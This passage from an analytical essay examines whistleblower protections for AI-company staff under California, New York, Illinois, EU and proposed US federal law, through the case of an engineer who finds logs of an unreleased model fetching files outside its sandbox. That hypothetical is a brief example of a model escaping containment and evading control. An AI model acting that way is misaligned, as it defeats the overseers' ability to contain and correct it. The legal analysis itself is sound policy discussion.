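Most of the companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in any job who report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. An engineer can be wrong about the violation and still be protected, but she must have one in mind.

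SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and fills part of this gap. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who also works on risk and can investigate.

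*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an autonomous cyberattack, a model committing a crime such as murder or theft on its own, or a model evading control.

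The engineer tests models, so the law probably covers her, and a model that leaves its sandbox may well be evading control. The size of the harm is harder to establish, because four log entries about fetched files aren't evidence of harm on the scale of 50 deaths. She would have to argue from what the model could do next. An OpenAI employee who worried about the agents' message board in June 2026 would have had the same difficulty.

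Other serious dangers fall outside the law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes, a danger that would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. Writing about an earlier draft of SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI described a hypothetical model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final list of dangers doesn't mention conventional weapons either.

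SB 53 may help an employee more indirectly, by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. If such a company's framework promises a containment test before every release, skipping the test breaks state law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code then protects any employee in California who reports the violation, including a salesperson, even if the danger is small.

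The engineer should read her company's framework before she writes to anyone, because the law may not protect her if she reports only that she thinks a model is dangerous. It probably would protect her if she reported that the company had skipped a test the framework requires.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned against protecting only people who report breaches of company policy, because that would give companies a reason to avoid strong policies. SB 53 doesn't limit protection to those reports, but it still gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because staff can report more violations of a precise framework than of a vague one.

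Large developers must also give their risk staff an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it in good faith gets a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. This goes beyond OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for AI safety concerns. But if an employee reports a concern nine days before a release, the first update could arrive three weeks after the release.

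### New York and Illinois

If the engineer worked in her company's New York office, she would not need to find a violation to be protected. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She could report to a supervisor or a public body, but she would generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

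Illinois's law uses almost the same wording but covers all employees in the state. Two people who run the same test on the same model can therefore have different rights because one works in Chicago and the other in San Francisco.

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers much as California's SB 53 does, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An employee who knows her company missed the 72-hour deadline will have a clear legal violation to report.

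### The European Union

In Paris or Dublin, she would rely on the EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into national law. It protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. According to Kodama and Chen's timetable, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have been able to enforce this protection since August 2026. They can report internally or directly to an authority. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has an online tool for reports.

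Her difficulty is that the model is unreleased. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so ignoring a known danger could be a breach. The directive also treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model in her sandbox. She could answer that the company was about to release it without a proper assessment, and that her belief was reasonable even if she misread the definition. She can't be sure until a court settles the point.

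The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fits her case better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, which commits them not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks from their models and has reasonable grounds to believe it. She would not have to identify a breach, and the commitment covers poor performance reviews and hostile treatment as well as dismissal. However, the companies made this commitment to regulators, and it doesn't by itself give her a claim for lost pay.

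An engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's online tool, but using it doesn't bring her American employment contract under EU law.

### The proposed federal law

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. This last provision seems meant for warnings like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about spies.

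US law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. The standard sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover OnLabor's chatbot example, and four escapes by a model with strong hacking skills would be a reasonable case to bring.

The phrase about failing to respond appropriately is the weak point in the engineer's protection. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes removing the phrase because it creates an undefined and potentially double test. If she went to a regulator on the day she read the log, the company would not yet have had a chance to respond. If the company held a meeting and decided to release the model anyway, its lawyers could call the meeting an appropriate response.

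Under the bill, an employee could take her concern to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. It does not list journalists or outside safety groups, so a message to a researcher at METR would have no clear protection unless METR was acting for one of the listed recipients. California's laws have a similar limit, which is why Charlie Bullock doubted that they covered the disclosures at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

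No contract could waive these rights, including exit terms like OpenAI's old ones. A company also could not force an employee into private arbitration before she went to court.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

The Act had not become law by early December. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and that it was still pending in November. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups support it, but the Senate's health and labour committee has jurisdiction over it, and Grassley chairs a different committee.

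In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. This year's bill has been unusually contentious. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 4 December, leaders were expected to release the final text within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Until they do, staff can't know whether it includes the amendment.

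The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in June, contained its own whistleblower protections. The sponsors later split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. The rules for the most capable models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Whatever Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers.

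### Whether federal law would remove state protections

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For three years, the June draft would have barred state laws on how companies develop AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but argued that its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

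The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Laws that apply to everyone would stay in force, so Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should survive because they protect workers in every industry. SB 53's ban on retaliation is less certain to survive. The ban belongs to none of the three subjects, but it is part of a law about AI developers, and a company could argue that the law's requirement to run an anonymous reporting channel is one of the obligations Congress meant to override.

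Pre-emption could also weaken section 1102.5 without amending it, because the section protects reports of broken laws. If Congress removed California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, skipping a test would no longer break state law, and the salesperson who reported it might lose her protection. But section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, and the FRONTIER Act would create federal duties to write risk plans and report incidents. The effect on staff would depend on whether those duties were as specific as the ones they replaced.

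This risk has fallen since the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, is reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict. Its Republican sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which would stop states from requiring safety plans, outside evaluations or incident reports, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. The draft could narrow section 1102.5 in the same indirect way, though the company says it will rewrite the pre-emption language.

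In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order didn't repeal any of them. As of December 2026, the engineer in California has the same state protections she had in January.

States are still writing new protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill that would protect AI employees who disclose problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

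### Proving retaliation

Even if the law covers her report, the engineer has to show that it was connected to her dismissal. A company rarely admits that it fired someone for speaking up, so the outcome can depend on the rules about who must prove what.

| Law | What she must show | What the company must then show | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, both laws | The report probably contributed to her dismissal | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway | Damages and legal fees |
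| New York | The company dismissed her because of the report | A legitimate reason, which she can try to prove false | Her job back or future pay instead, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU directive | She made a report and then suffered harm | Justified grounds for its action | Compensation and temporary relief, with details set by each country |
| Proposed federal Act | The report contributed to her dismissal | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway | Her job back, double lost pay with interest, other damages and legal fees |

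Suppose a company says it fired an employee for discussing work on Signal, and the evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that it would have fired her even if she had never reported anything. In an ordinary civil case, the company would win because its account is more likely than not to be true. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard. Courts put no number on it, but lawyers often think of it as around 75 percent, and by that measure the company would lose.

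The company's best evidence would be records showing that it had dismissed less outspoken employees for the same use of Signal. She can ask a court to make the company produce those records, which may help her as much as the rule on proof.

### The case for narrower protection

Employers have reasonable objections to a broad law, including that it could expose trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure could also endanger people if it explained how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

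Restricting who may receive a report removes most of the risk of exposing company secrets or dangerous information, and the existing laws and the federal bill all do so to some degree. A regulator can read about a dangerous capability without publishing the details. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government office or hotline for AI reports, which would reassure companies about their secrets and give employees more reason to think someone will use their reports. Its value would depend on its security and on whether anyone there could understand technical evidence such as log files.

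Current trade secret law arguably goes too far in the other direction by protecting too few reports. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from lawsuits and prosecution if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer suspects a danger but not a violation. SB 53 might stop her company from firing her over the report, but she could still worry about being sued over the technical details in it. The federal bill might not remove that worry, because it protects only a "lawful act", and a company could argue that revealing its secrets was unlawful. An explicit exemption for confidential reports of danger would remove this uncertainty.

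Unfounded reports are another concern, because anyone can call a model dangerous and AI researchers disagree widely about which models are. The usual safeguard is to require that people reasonably believe what they report, which excludes made-up claims but allows honest mistakes. The federal bill also offers no payment for reports, so people have less to gain from a weak one. Protecting only people whose concerns turn out to be right would go too far, because nobody can confirm a danger that was averted in time.

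Employers also worry about losing the ability to discipline people. An engineer who expects to be fired for poor work could send a safety report on Monday and call her dismissal on Friday retaliation. The company can still dismiss her if it has strong evidence that her work was the reason, but some managers will keep a poor performer for six more months to avoid a lawsuit. The law imposes this burden on fair employers too. That burden seems acceptable when the concern is a danger to the public, provided managers record performance problems as they arise.

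Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, raises the further objection that rewards can give an employee a reason to go to the government before telling her company. The Justice Department pays people for reporting some corporate crimes, but only if it didn't already know about them. This could lead people to bypass a manager who could fix the problem quickly. The federal AI bill avoids this incentive by paying nothing and by protecting internal reports as well as external ones. Debevoise advises employers to answer concerns promptly and explain their decisions, because frustrated employees are more likely to report outside the company.

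### Whether protection changes what people do

Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 has led AI staff to report more. The law is less than a year old, and 2026 brought so many incidents that a rise in reports alone would be weak evidence of its effect. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised figures each year on reports from covered employees. A researcher with access to the companies' records could learn more by comparing staff the law protects with staff it doesn't. SB 53 protects risk staff but not most of their colleagues, so if the law works, internal reports of serious danger should have risen more since January 2026 among risk staff than among other engineers at the same company.

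Evidence from outside AI on whether legal protection increases reporting is mixed. Protection from dismissal greatly increased reporting in the Hamburg laboratory game, but that protection was automatic and perfect. As a federal employee, the Federal Aviation Administration safety specialist presumably had protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger", the standard that Grassley's bill would extend to AI staff. That protection was evidently not enough for her to speak to investigators about the Washington air collision before her retirement was final.

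Employees have reason to doubt that they would win a retaliation case. In the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's protections, employees won only 3.6 percent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided, according to a 2007 analysis by the law professor Richard Moberly. That figure excludes settlements, and some of the losing claims were surely weak. But Sarbanes-Oxley has the same favourable rules on proof as Grassley's bill, so those rules don't guarantee that employees win.

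In the earlier calculation, the engineer valued reporting at $200,000, expected to lose $250,000 of equity on average and put her effort at $10,000, so she stayed silent. Suppose she believes the law gives her some chance of recovering the whole loss. She will report only if that chance is above 24 percent. At 30 percent, her expected loss falls to $175,000 and she speaks up. At 3.6 percent, it is still $241,000 and she stays silent.

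Full recovery is also unlikely. Suppose she earns a salary of $300,000 and spends 18 months out of work. Double back pay under the federal bill would come to $900,000, which is less than the $1.25 million of unvested equity she lost. The bill would also allow other damages, but it doesn't mention equity, and the two sides could argue for years about what shares in a private company would have been worth. Getting her job back might restore the grant, if she were willing to work for the people who fired her.

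Delay adds to the loss. Under the bill, she would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if the department had made no final decision after 180 days. She would have earned almost $250,000 of equity in that time on her four-year, $2 million grant. She would probably need money for rent, and perhaps for a lawyer, long before any award arrived. Temporary relief, which a court can order in some cases, may be worth more to her than a larger sum in three years.

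Blacklisting is even harder for the law to prevent. Grassley's bill explicitly forbids it and also covers discrimination after someone has left. But if a founder at another laboratory hears over dinner that the engineer is difficult and ignores her application, she will have no document to show a judge. In a field this small, she might win her case against one company without learning why the others didn't call her.

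Legal protection also depends on whether agencies use their powers. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's contracts, relying partly on a rule against agreements that impede contact with the commission. Debevoise reports that the commission has since given less priority to enforcing that rule, and that its awards to whistleblowers fell steeply, to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. The rule's wording had not changed, but an engineer who trusted it in 2024 would have had good reason to feel less safe two years later.
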